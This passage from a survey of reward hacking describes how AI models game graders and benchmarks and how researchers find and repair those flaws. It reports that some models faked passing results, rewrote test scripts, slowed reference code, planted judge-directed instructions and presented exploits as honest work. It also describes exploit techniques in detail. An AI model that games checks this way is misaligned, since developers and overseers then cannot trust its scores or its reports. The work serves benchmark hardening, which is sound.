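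RAID trains its agents one after another and masks the reward for strategies it has already found. When an agent finishes training, the program lets it score 100 goals and records the average shot position and the most common shot type. If *r*(*z*) is the normal reward for a strategy *z*, later agents receive

*r*′(*z*) = 0 if *z* uses the same shot type as a recorded strategy from within two metres of its position

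*r*′(*z*) = *r*(*z*) otherwise.

A later agent can therefore earn reward from the same spot with a different shot, or with the same shot from farther away. Fuchs and colleagues chose the two-metre rule after feedback from the game's developers. A tester can change the distance without knowing much about reinforcement learning, or start with a list of known strategies so that the agents look for others.

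The list stays fixed while each agent trains. Some earlier methods trained several different agents at once, so what counted as different kept changing, which could make training unstable. Training the agents one after another is slow. On one PC, ten agents took 14 hours, and a second experiment with 30 agents took 48 hours.

The RAID experiments found the two ordinary patterns and eight other strategies in their first ten rounds. The rule covers only the shot, but it also led agents to play differently before it. For example, two agents shot from almost the same spot but skated there from opposite sides, one for a backhand and the other for a snapshot.

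RAID recorded only strategies that scored at least 10% of the time. In the longer experiment, 19 of the 30 agents met this threshold, but only three of the last 11 did, so the team stopped there. The other experiment had found at least one strategy that this one missed, so the decline doesn't mean the search had found every strategy. Because a search can miss strategies, not finding an exploit again after a repair doesn't prove that the repair worked.

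When the team first showed RAID's results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The experiments used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits were still unfixed. Fuchs and colleagues don't say which six exploits these were, to avoid helping players use them. The match is good evidence that RAID finds weaknesses that matter to testers, but we can't tell what share of them it finds because the paper doesn't give the total number of exploits the testers knew about.

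Some agents also learned to score without shooting, which broke the team's measure of variety. The team had assumed that every goal starts with a shot, so the program recorded a strategy only when the agent took one. Goals scored without a shot were not recorded, and later agents could presumably have kept earning reward for them. The final version uses the puck's last position before the goal when there is no shot.

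The average shot position can also be misleading. One agent learned to shoot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than two metres from the average, so later agents could still earn reward for copying them. If an agent used two spots more than four metres apart equally often, the average would fall between them and the rule would exclude neither. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters instead.

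### Why people still judge the strategies

RAID produces a list of ways to score often, and some of them may be good hockey. The game should reward a player who draws the goalkeeper out of position and shoots into the open net. But the agent earns the same reward for this as for exploiting a mistake in the goalkeeper's programming. RAID therefore leaves human testers and developers to decide which strategies the game should allow. The designers of FIFA 99 likewise accepted many of the scoring sequences as realistic football but considered others unrealistic enough to fix.

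Fuchs and colleagues argue that exploits are too varied to define before anyone has seen them, and the goals scored without a shot support this. If developers could write a complete rule for exploits, they could reward agents only for finding them. In practice, people can review a short list of strategies after training, which takes much less work than playing for hours to find them.

Identifying simpler flaws also takes some judgement. In EA's 2021 study, an unusual number of episodes ending in one place suggested that characters were getting stuck there. This exposed an accidental gap between two platforms, but it also flagged a pit that the designers had built as a trap, and nothing in the agents' movements distinguished the two. Language models can do part of this work. TITAN uses them to identify bugs but still involves people in the decision.

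Designers can leave more of the judging to a program when they know the highest score honest play can earn. In the courier's world, any total above five is wrong. NHL 26 has no such limit. A forward who scores on nine attempts out of ten might be exploiting the goalkeeper or playing as the designers hoped.

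## Language-model agents that search graders for exploits

The developers of a game like NHL 26 can't write a formula that rewards an agent only for exploits, but they can describe an exploit in words as earning the reward without doing the task. A language model can work from that description without a training run first. It reads the files it can reach, guesses how the grader works, and builds something that might pass. Such attacks are cheap. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) paid $1.43 for a model to write 127 attempted exploits for 50 programming tasks.

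In the courier's world, an attacker that read the grader's code could spot flaw D, the repeated delivery, before making a single move.

### What the attacker is told

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) added a short note to each task, instructing the agent to fake a passing result and warning that an honest solution would not count. In the KernelBench note, they told the agent that its score was its speed-up over the standard GPU routine, with no upper limit, and that it could use any means.

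In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up from October 2026, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues told the attacker that it was an authorised tester in an isolated sandbox. If it found no exploit, it had to report that instead of solving the task. Honest solutions also earn the reward, so someone would have to separate them from the exploits later.

Attackers succeed much more often when they have more information. Zeng and colleagues tested three models on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent uses typed commands to do jobs such as repairing a script or configuring a server. Each model made three attempts per task under each of three conditions. The table gives the attack success rate before any repairs.

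| Attacker | Task only | Task and eight known exploits | Task and the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

These rates are higher than they would be for typical tasks, because the team chose tasks that a weaker model had already exploited. The columns can still be usefully compared, and access to the grader's code raised every model's success rate by 29 to 60 percentage points.

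A KernelBench task shows how reading the grader's code can help an attacker. The score is the reference routine's running time divided by the agent's, so an attacker can raise it by slowing down the reference. One attacker that could read the grader found the reference routine in memory and made it do pointless calculations before each timed run. The grader reported a 93,862-fold speed-up. An attacker could think of this knowing only the formula for the score, but none of 49 attempts without the grader's code used it.

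Agents in training usually can't see the grader, so an exploit that depends on the name of an internal variable may never matter. Zhong and colleagues told attackers with code access to ignore exploits that nobody could plausibly find without that access. Zeng and colleagues dropped this restriction and assumed an attacker who already knew the defences.

### How a success is confirmed

An attacker that earns the full reward may have solved the task honestly. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains records of attacks by three models on terminal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the reward 2,146 times, but 1,027 of those runs were honest solutions, despite its instructions to attack. Only 38 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1,533 rewarded runs were honest. Counting every rewarded run as an exploit would have nearly doubled Claude's exploit count and barely changed Gemini's.

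Another language model therefore judged each rewarded run, and classified 3,632 of 4,848 (75%) as exploits. Zhong and colleagues then examined the first 49 environments in which the judge had reported an exploit, and found no false alarms. This is good evidence that the tasks labelled hackable are hackable, although the first 49 are not a random sample. They didn't check for exploits that the judge had missed.

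The exploits may have been fairly easy for the judge to detect because the attackers often explained what they were doing. Bercovich and colleagues tested how much such explanations help. A judge that saw the attackers' full reasoning caught 82% of the exploits while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. It caught 44% when the team removed all the attackers' commentary and left only their actions and the results.

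### Eight assumptions that exploits break

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported exploits and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes, each corresponding to a wrong assumption the designers made.

| Flaw class | What the designers assumed | An exploit that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent can't affect the program that runs the tests | In SWE-bench Verified, a submission includes a settings file that the test program loads automatically, and the file marks every test as passed |
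| Answers within reach | The agent can't look up the answer | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Running the agent's input as code | An answer is only data | An AgentBench answer contains code that makes the grader accept every later answer |
| Instructions to a model judge | The judge treats the answer only as something to assess | A WebArena answer tells the judge to mark it correct |
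| Weak text matching | Only a correct answer contains the expected words | One WebArena answer lists every number from 0 to 999, plus "yes", "no", "true" and "false" |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Invalid work leads to a failing score | In MLE-bench, a submission makes the scoring code crash, and the benchmark doesn't record a failure |
| Trusting the agent's files | The grader wrote the result it reads | A FrontierSWE agent writes a winning score in the results file before the grader runs |
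| Excessive permissions | The agent will use only what the task requires | An AgentBench submission takes control of the computer that hosts the test |

Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make the other flaws more damaging. For example, the AgentBench submission gets the grader to run its code and then takes over the host.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

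Wang and colleagues built these eight classes into BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. In reconnaissance, the agent finds the code that runs and scores the tasks. It lists every task and maps the places where something under a test-taker's control reaches the grader.
2. In the flaw scan, it checks for each of the eight classes and for faults in individual tasks. Ordinary code scanners supply leads, such as every place where the grader runs text as code, but they often miss errors of logic.
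3. In exploit construction, it writes a program that runs the benchmark from start to finish and scores as high as possible without solving anything. A further pass checks that the program followed the rules.

The rules are meant to exclude cheating by whoever runs the benchmark. An exploit must use the official starting procedure and an ordinary agent set-up, and it can't alter the benchmark beforehand. It can use only the information and actions available to a model during the evaluation. A script usually takes the place of the model, so the audit shows what a model could do but doesn't measure how often any model would do it.

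BenchJack audited ten benchmarks and reported 219 flaws. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE and SkillsBench for programming, MLE-bench for machine learning, NetArena for managing networks, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, WebArena, and the mixed collection AgentBench. BenchJack's exploits reached near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, where the exploit worked on the database tasks.

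Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or a whole benchmark, and the benchmark-wide flaws caused nearly all the damage. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a loose test in one of them can add at most 0.2 percentage points to a cheating agent's score. The settings file that marks every test as passed raises the score to about 100% by itself, and the agent doesn't have to read the task. On six of the ten benchmarks, the main exploit depended on poor isolation or on a grader that relied on files the agent could change. These design flaws are also harder to fix than a loose test.

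The total of 219 flaws is less reliable than the scores, because it includes every flaw the scan reported, and BenchJack confirmed only those its exploits used. The scores have limitations too. BenchJack was allowed to test only a sample of tasks when a benchmark was expensive to run, so some scores may be extrapolations. In one version of the WebArena exploit, the script that replaced the agent's model also supplied the judge's answers, which an agent couldn't do in a normal evaluation.

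But agents do exploit design flaws without such help. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fixes from the project's history, which the benchmark had left on the agent's computer.

### Attacking terminal tasks one at a time

BenchJack looks for one exploit that works across a benchmark. In a June 2026 audit, Zhong and colleagues instead asked how many individual tasks an attacker could exploit without seeing the grader's code. They had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attack tasks from five collections, including two versions of Terminal-Bench and SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks. They found that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were hackable. Bercovich and colleagues' account of the same project shows that the 1,968 include 108 duplicates, so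 about 17% of distinct tasks were hackable.

The models first made over 40,000 attempts across all the tasks, which produced 395 candidate tasks. They then attacked the candidates again, and the team used automatic classification and manual spot checks to decide which were hackable.

Most of the exploits were simple. Bercovich and colleagues classified 2,243 of the 3,632 as solutions that pass the tests but contain no real logic. One task asked for a program to diagnose failing disks from their data. The test files had names such as "healthy" and "failing", so the attacker wrote a program that read the names and ignored the data. Another task required a computer to report three screen resolutions. One attacker replaced the program that reports resolutions with one that always printed those three, and others passed with fake software packages or a fake display process.

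### Why two audits disagree about Terminal-Bench 2.0

The June audit found 13 hackable tasks among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used version. Zeng and colleagues' October paper reports 47. Stronger attackers don't seem to explain the increase, because both papers name the same three models and describe the same procedure. Both also report 4,848 rewarded runs, 3,632 exploits and 238 hackable SETA tasks. The only difference is in the Terminal-Bench family of collections, where the number of hackable tasks rises from 85 to 171, bringing the total from 323 to 409.

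Neither paper explains the increase. Double counting is not enough to account for it, because the dataset that Bercovich and colleagues released in April has only 107 tasks in the Terminal-Bench family even when shared tasks are counted once for each collection. A looser standard of proof doesn't seem to be enough either, because 409 exceeds even the 395 candidates from the first stage.

The April dataset supports the lower figure. It lists 14 hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to June's 13, and assigns all 3,632 exploits to 331 tasks. If the October paper counts the same exploits, they can't be spread over 409 tasks. The figure of 47 may include results from other attacks, but until someone explains it, the lower count is safer to cite for these three attackers.

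Even if the count of 13 is correct, the other 76 tasks may still be vulnerable. BenchJack scored nearly 100% on Terminal-Bench because the agent and the grader shared an environment. Zhong and colleagues also told Gemini 3.1 Pro about a known exploit of this kind, in which a program left running in the background waits for the test script and replaces it. Gemini then earned the reward in 87% of its attempts on 77 tasks from the original Terminal-Bench and version 2.0. Most of those tasks were vulnerable, but attackers seldom found the weakness without the hint.

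### Comparing exploits with the correct fix

A judge that reads an attacker's explanation can be wrong about whether the attacker's solution is correct. For programming tasks, a tester can check by running that solution alongside the reference solution. Rajan first published a study of such tasks in June 2026 and later added this check. The November revision covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from the Python projects Astropy and Django.

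The attacker received the bug report, the tests it had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the fix it must not submit. It wrote up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran those in which it expressed enough confidence. The check of each passing patch had two steps:

1. A program compared the patch with the reference solution, ignoring differences in spacing and comments. Matching text meant that the attacker had submitted the correct fix.
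2. For the remaining patches, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. The script ran on both the patch and the reference solution. Rajan counted the task as hackable if any passing patch gave a different result.

The second step is differential testing against the reference solution. The test runs each input twice on the reference solution so that Rajan can discard inputs whose results vary between runs.

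With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 patches passed the tests across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the correct fix. The June version had counted all 14 tasks (28.6%) as hackable, and the check reduced this to 11 (22.4%). One real exploit detected which test was calling the code and skipped the faulty step only for that test. Another applied a database setting only for the exact file names used in the test.

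Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, found exploits in 57.8% of the same tasks, averaged over three runs. The tests were unchanged, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker and means little unless the attacker is named.

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differed from the reference | Tasks where it differed on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
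| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closer to the situation of an agent in training, which doesn't see the reference solution. Without the excerpt, the attacker often submitted the correct fix by accident. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the reference, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see what to avoid. It named one of these patches "minimal true fix". When a bug needs only a small change, the shortest way to pass the tests may be to fix it. The model may also have remembered some of these fixes, since the benchmark is public.

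A patch that behaves differently from the reference solution isn't always wrong, because a bug can have several valid fixes. The stricter right-hand column counts only differences on cases that the bug report describes. Rajan read Sonnet 4's passing patches, and counting only those that looked like exploits gives 16.3%. No person read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the 57.8% is best understood as the share of tasks whose tests accept some change in behaviour. The share whose tests accept a clearly wrong fix is probably lower.

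### Wrong fixes in training data

The same comparison can find wrong fixes from agents that weren't trying to cheat. SWE-smith, a project that creates programming tasks by inserting bugs, released 5,016 recorded attempts that its developers had used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the correct fixes and found that 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case in the bug report.

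A language model reviewed the 169 patches and judged 60 of them wrong (6.9% of the 873). A second model also reviewed them. Both models judged 6.4% of the 873 wrong, and at least one model judged 10.5% wrong. One wrong patch recognised the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. Another removed security checks from a login service. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained model's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference solution did, so reference solutions can also depart from the task.

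A later search of the remaining SWE-smith attempts brought the number of wrong fixes to 324. Wrong fixes made up 5.4% of the patches compared in R2E-Gym and 2.3% of those in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, two other public training sets. No person labelled any of these cases.

It is unclear how much harm such examples do. Rajan didn't train a model to find out, but cites an experiment on simple programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on problems outside the training set.

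### From hackable tasks to wrong passes

Rajan also checked whether models score higher on hackable tasks, using 134 published sets of results for SWE-bench. Models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all tasks that Sonnet 5.5 passed by any means, including the correct fix. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy the tasks are to pass, though results pooled over several attacker runs suggest that weak tests add modestly to it.

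On DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark, one attempt with the tests hidden and one with them visible found 9 hackable tasks out of 112. Yet when Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches by leading models with the reference solutions, a series of model reviews confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. This estimate is deliberately low, because a patch counted as wrong only if it showed a measured difference on a stated requirement and three reviews agreed. Another team's tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on DeepSWE. The two studies used different models and attempts, but the size of the gap suggests that the measured error rate depends heavily on the rule for confirming a wrong pass.

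Attackers found less to exploit in Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An agent with up to an hour per task earned no reward on any of 61 tasks. Rajan then used a method closer to fuzzing, taking the correct outputs for 40 tasks, corrupting them in known ways, and submitting them. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong, though none of the attackers had exploited any of these graders. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the minima were missing.

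### Attackers trained by reward

A prompted attacker can test only the exploits it comes up with. Training can also reinforce an exploit that an agent finds by chance, as happened with the agents that learned to score without shooting in NHL 26.

Zhong and colleagues collected examples of exploits from language models trained to write fast GPU routines. One project, CUDA-L1, reported that in 82 of 250 runs, the routine moved its real work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer didn't measure. Another, CUDA Agent, produced routines that switched on a faster, less precise mode for themselves and switched it off before the reference routine ran. At least nine of ten sampled results in its public archive fitted this pattern. The projects aimed to produce faster code, so the exploits were a by-product of training.

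A tester can also deliberately train an attacker, as Beigi, Jin and colleagues do in *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (2026). Their attacker targets a learned reward model, a neural network that scores answers in place of a hand-written grader. According to Wang and colleagues, the trained attacker helps detect spurious correlations in the reward model, meaning features that raise the score without making the answer better. The network has no written scoring rules for an attacker to read, but the attacker can learn from the scores.

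The research group EleutherAI has explored another option, fine-tuning an attacker model on known exploits. The important test is whether the model finds types of exploit missing from its training, since a fixed catalogue already covers the known ones.

As with the scoring strategies in NHL 26, testers still have to tell a trained attacker's exploits from good work. One proposal is to run the training once with an added instruction to announce every exploit, then search the transcripts for announcements. The drop in the judge's detection rate from 82% to 44% suggests that open explanations would help a great deal. But the method works only if the agent recognises its exploits and reports them honestly. Bercovich and colleagues found 38 runs in which attackers presented the exploit as legitimate work, even though they had been told to cheat.

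## Repairing a flaw and searching again

Repairing one flaw can make another the most rewarding to exploit. For example, the designers of the courier environment could fix flaw D, the repeated delivery of a parcel, by numbering the parcels and rewarding only one delivery per number. But if flaw B, which copies parcels in a corner, gives each copy a new number, delivering copies becomes the best remaining exploit.

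A repair can also reject honest work. The designers might instead give no point for any parcel that the courier has picked up more than once. That stops flaw D too, but a courier that puts a parcel down on the way and comes back for it would lose a point it had earned. So after a repair, the designers need to search for exploits again and check that honest solutions still pass.

### Replaying the old exploit

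The simplest test of a repair is to run the recorded exploit again. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe a SWE-bench Pro task that passed this test but could still be exploited. An agent had looked up the official fix in the project's history. A repair blocked the command it had used, so the replay failed. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the agent's computer, and one of seven new attempts read it.

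In another of their cases, three models had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from the shapes of its parts, and all three downloaded a finished description instead. Each found it in a different place, so blocking those addresses would have left others open. The repair therefore cut off network access. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed, by working from the shapes of the parts as intended. That pass showed that the repaired task was still possible, which nine failures would have left in doubt.

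Wang and colleagues found the same problem on whole benchmarks. After BenchJack exploited their ten benchmarks, a coding agent repaired each one using the exploit and BenchJack's list of flaws. The original exploits then scored almost nothing. But when BenchJack searched the repaired versions, it found new exploits, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. BenchJack could still exploit 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23% in SWE-bench Pro.

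The main difference between repairs that held and repairs that failed was whether the grader's data was isolated from the agent. Repairs mostly held when a separate process or machine, outside the agent's control, produced that data. When the agent and the grader share a computer, the agent can usually tamper with whatever the repair adds.

Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of repair and renewed search on the four better-isolated benchmarks. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits there. The attacker and the repairing agent both ran on Claude Code, so they may well have overlooked the same flaws.

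### The attacker, the fixer and the solver

Zhong and colleagues automated the whole cycle with three language-model agents. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker tries to earn the full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts and sees the records of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. The fixer studies the successful exploit and edits a copy of the grader to reject it. If it decides that the attacker solved the task honestly, it changes nothing.
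3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited grader. If it passes, the edit becomes permanent. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop includes the solver because a grader that rejects everything would satisfy the other two. Before the first round, the solver also gets up to four attempts at the original task. The loop skips any task the solver can't solve, since later failures on that task would not be evidence about the repairs.

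The team wanted to use a cheap model to prepare graders for stronger ones. Gemini 3 Flash played both attacker and fixer, and the team then tested the repaired graders with attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7. To make up for Flash's weakness, the team let it read the grader's code when attacking, which the stronger models couldn't do. The team also pooled repairs across tasks. KernelBench tasks all use the same grading program, and the final grader for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

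### KernelBench: a grader that blocked everyone

On KernelBench, the team collected 15 published exploit strategies and had Gemini 3.1 Pro use them in 133 attacks. The model also made 49 attacks without hints and 49 honest attempts. The table gives the share of each group that passed different versions of the grader.

| Version of the grader | Known exploits | Attacks without hints | Honest solutions |
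|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 11 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Round 13, the last | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 13, with two restrictions relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The loop had blocked the exploits, but at most of these checkpoints it had also blocked every honest solution. To save time, the team had used the reference solution as the solver. Honest agents usually load their GPU code with a standard function shown in the task's instructions, but the reference solution doesn't use it. When the fixer blocked that function, the reference solution still passed, so the loop didn't detect the problem.

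In round 11 the fixer tested the function itself, found the problem and narrowed the restriction, but later rounds copied the broad version back from the shared pool. After the run, the team showed the fixer the honest solutions that had failed, and it relaxed two restrictions without letting any of the attacks through. Claude Opus 4.7's unhinted attacks fell from 61% to 0%, and 92% of its honest solutions passed.

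Even the last row of the table is weaker evidence than it seems. The team generated the attacks once and replayed them against every version of the grader, so the stronger models never searched the repaired version for new exploits. The weaker attacker inside the loop did attack each new version, and it was still finding exploits when the run ended.

When that attacker had neither the grader's code nor the shared pool, it gave up after two rounds, and 52% of the known exploits still worked. Only 2% still worked when it had the code alone, and 6% when it had the pool alone.

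### Terminal-Bench: fewer exploits, fewer solutions

The team ran the loop on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks with a language model as the solver. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded 39% of the time before the repairs and 17% after. When it was given one of eight known exploits, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. People had devised those exploits, and the loop can repair only the flaws its own attacker finds.

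The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. On a task about debugging a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with those of a reference. This caught attackers who faked a signal that the calculation had finished, but it also rejected honest solvers who had added regularisation, a common technique that changes the gradients. A single pass by the solver shows only that the grader accepts one of what may be many honest solutions.

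### Moving the grader out of reach

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues added a separation step before the loop. A program runs the reference solution and records which files it changes. The agent then works in one sandbox, and the program copies only files of that kind into a second sandbox, where the grader runs. This prevents the agent from replacing the test program or leaving a background process running to interfere with it. The first list of files is deliberately broad, and the fixer can shorten it later.

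They also replaced the single solver check with three different checks. First, a reviewer rejects repairs that weaken the tests or change the task. Second, saved honest solutions must still pass. Finally, a new solver that hasn't seen the reference solution or the grader must solve the task.

GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model, did the attacking and fixing. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 then succeeded on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with new attempts on each version.

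| State of the tasks | Attack, task only | Attack with known exploits | Attack with the grader's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Grader separated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped more than half of the blind attacks and most of the known exploits, many of which depended on a shared computer. It did almost nothing against an attacker that could read the grader, because such an attacker can find and exploit loose tests without tampering with the grading program.

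Fifteen rounds of repair reduced that last figure to 63.1%, and Opus 5 still exploited 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. How much this matters depends on what agents know about the grader. Many benchmarks publish their graders, and a model could have read one during training.

The loop was also much less effective without separation. After all the rounds, Opus 5 still succeeded in 33.3% of blind attacks and 82.0% of attacks with known exploits. Hiding the grader's code from Luna also made the loop less effective. Opus 5's final success rate when given the code was 91.2% instead of 63.1%.

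Without any checks on honest work, only 71.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts passed. On one task, all 11 saved solutions passed after a repair, but the repair had removed from the list a file that a different honest solution needed. When the new solver failed, the fixer put the file back.

The pattern was similar in other environments. On 53 KernelBench tasks, the success rate of Opus 5's blind attacks fell from 93.1% to zero, but 81.1% of its attacks with access to the grader's code still worked. On 155 automatically generated SETA tasks, the success rate of blind attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and the rate of honest passes fell from 95.3% to 90.3%.

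### One large repair or many small ones

Repeated search takes a lot of compute, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether a single thorough repair would be enough. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task, in at most 45 attempts, and gave them all to the fixer at once.

| Method | Attack, task only | Attack with the grader's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, with the three checks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
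| One repair, without the checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Up to 15 rounds, with the checks | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated repair was clearly better, but part of the advantage may come from giving the fixer more chances to edit the grader rather than from attacking each new version. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

One task suggests that the new attacks do matter. The task is to correct a calculation in the astronomy library Astropy. After separation, the program still copied the whole project folder, including tests that the agent could replace. The fixer restricted the copying to one file and added its own tests. The attacker then disabled the outside function that those tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, but the attacker overwrote that too, so the fixer built the comparison into the tests. In later attacks, the attacker made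 up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, and the fixer made another repair each time.

In the end, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts with the grader's code. It succeeded in all three against the single repair, because that version still relied on the outside comparison function. The attacks collected beforehand had given the fixer no reason to replace that function.

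### Tests that reject the reference solution

Letting a language model decide when a repair is finished is risky. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and each test was meant to fail on a particular exploit. A useful test must also pass on the reference solution, but of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on it. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

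A model judge then decided whether the tests blocked the exploits. In a run without the reference check, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired. Rajan ran the tests on both the exploits and the reference solutions and could confirm only one of the repairs.

Across four versions of the experiment, the judge classified a test as blocking an exploit 92 times. Running the test could settle 61 of these cases, and the judge was right in 31. In the other 30 cases, 14 tests failed on the reference solution, and 16 blocked nothing because they passed on both the exploit and the reference solution.

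Eight tasks are too few to compare the versions, and Sonnet 4 was an old model by the time of the study. A bug that nobody noticed at first also made the program load the wrong exploit texts in three of the four runs, so most of the tests targeted exploits other than the confirmed ones. The run with seven claimed repairs wasn't affected.

Models do better when a program runs every test before accepting it. In later work on the SWE-smith training data, Rajan obtained, for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes, a test that passes on the reference solution and fails on that fix. Each test is only proven to catch that one patch, so a different wrong patch could still pass.

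### SWE-bench Pro V2

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro revised the benchmark. They repaired 391 of its 731 public tasks and retired 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging the 200 tasks that two automated audits had flagged, or about two hours per task.

If a test required something that the instruction had left out, the engineers added it to the instruction. They never changed a test to match an instruction, because loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new text. The change went into the benchmark only if that solution passed. This guards against thinking an instruction is complete because you already know what it means, which is an easy mistake to make when you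 have seen the answer.

The maintainers also began to grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Before that, a script that solved nothing could replace the Python program with one that reported success. Some agents that couldn't download a software library had built a fake one outside their patch. Those attempts passed on the agent's own computer but failed in the fresh copy.

Most of the repairs fixed tasks where the benchmark rejected correct work. In 228 of the repaired tasks, the main problem was the grading set-up or the environment, and in 119 it was an instruction that omitted a requirement. The engineers retired 33 tasks because their tests checked too little, and strengthened the tests of only one. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, now passes 99.4% of the tasks.

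Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, making one attempt with the tests hidden and one with them visible. The model found exploits for 23. One program was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to reject unsafe arguments but rejected only the two in the tests. A fresh environment can't stop these exploits, because the cheating is inside the patch.

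The maintainers' search methods help explain what they missed. In one of the two final audits, they checked whether the task was to blame for failed runs, so they couldn't find a wrong patch that had passed. In the other, they read and compared the instructions, tests and reference solutions without running anything. We can't tell from the 23% how much of the 99.4% is undeserved, since a model can solve a hackable task without hacking it.

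### Terminal-Bench 2.1

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although its designers had reviewed and attacked the tasks before release. Agents gathered user reports and records of past runs, ran the reference solutions and proposed changes. A person had to approve each change, which was necessary because only 57.1% of the tasks the agents flagged were eventually repaired.

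In 57% of the 28 tasks, the instruction and the grader disagreed. In 29%, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight. In 43%, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release. Some tasks had more than one problem. Repairs for these outside changes may not last, because the next update can break the task again. Buchanan and colleagues call the growing backlog of such defects maintenance debt.

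When 19 agents were run on the old and new versions, individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and rankings by up to three places, but the overall order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). Most of the change came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from at most 15% to above 50%. Agents had often produced correct solutions that the old grader rejected.

As with SWE-bench Pro V2, a revision that mainly helps honest solutions can leave exploits in place. Rajan found four wrong solutions that had passed in public leaderboard runs of Terminal-Bench 2, and version 2.1 fixed none of the gaps that let them through. The later Terminal-Bench 4.1 is harder to exploit. Rajan's attacks worked on 2 of its 62 tasks, and only when the attacker had read the grader. By then, the maintainers had adopted an early version of the attacker-fixer-solver loop to check their tasks, but nobody has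 measured how much the loop contributed to the improvement.

### When honest and dishonest work look the same

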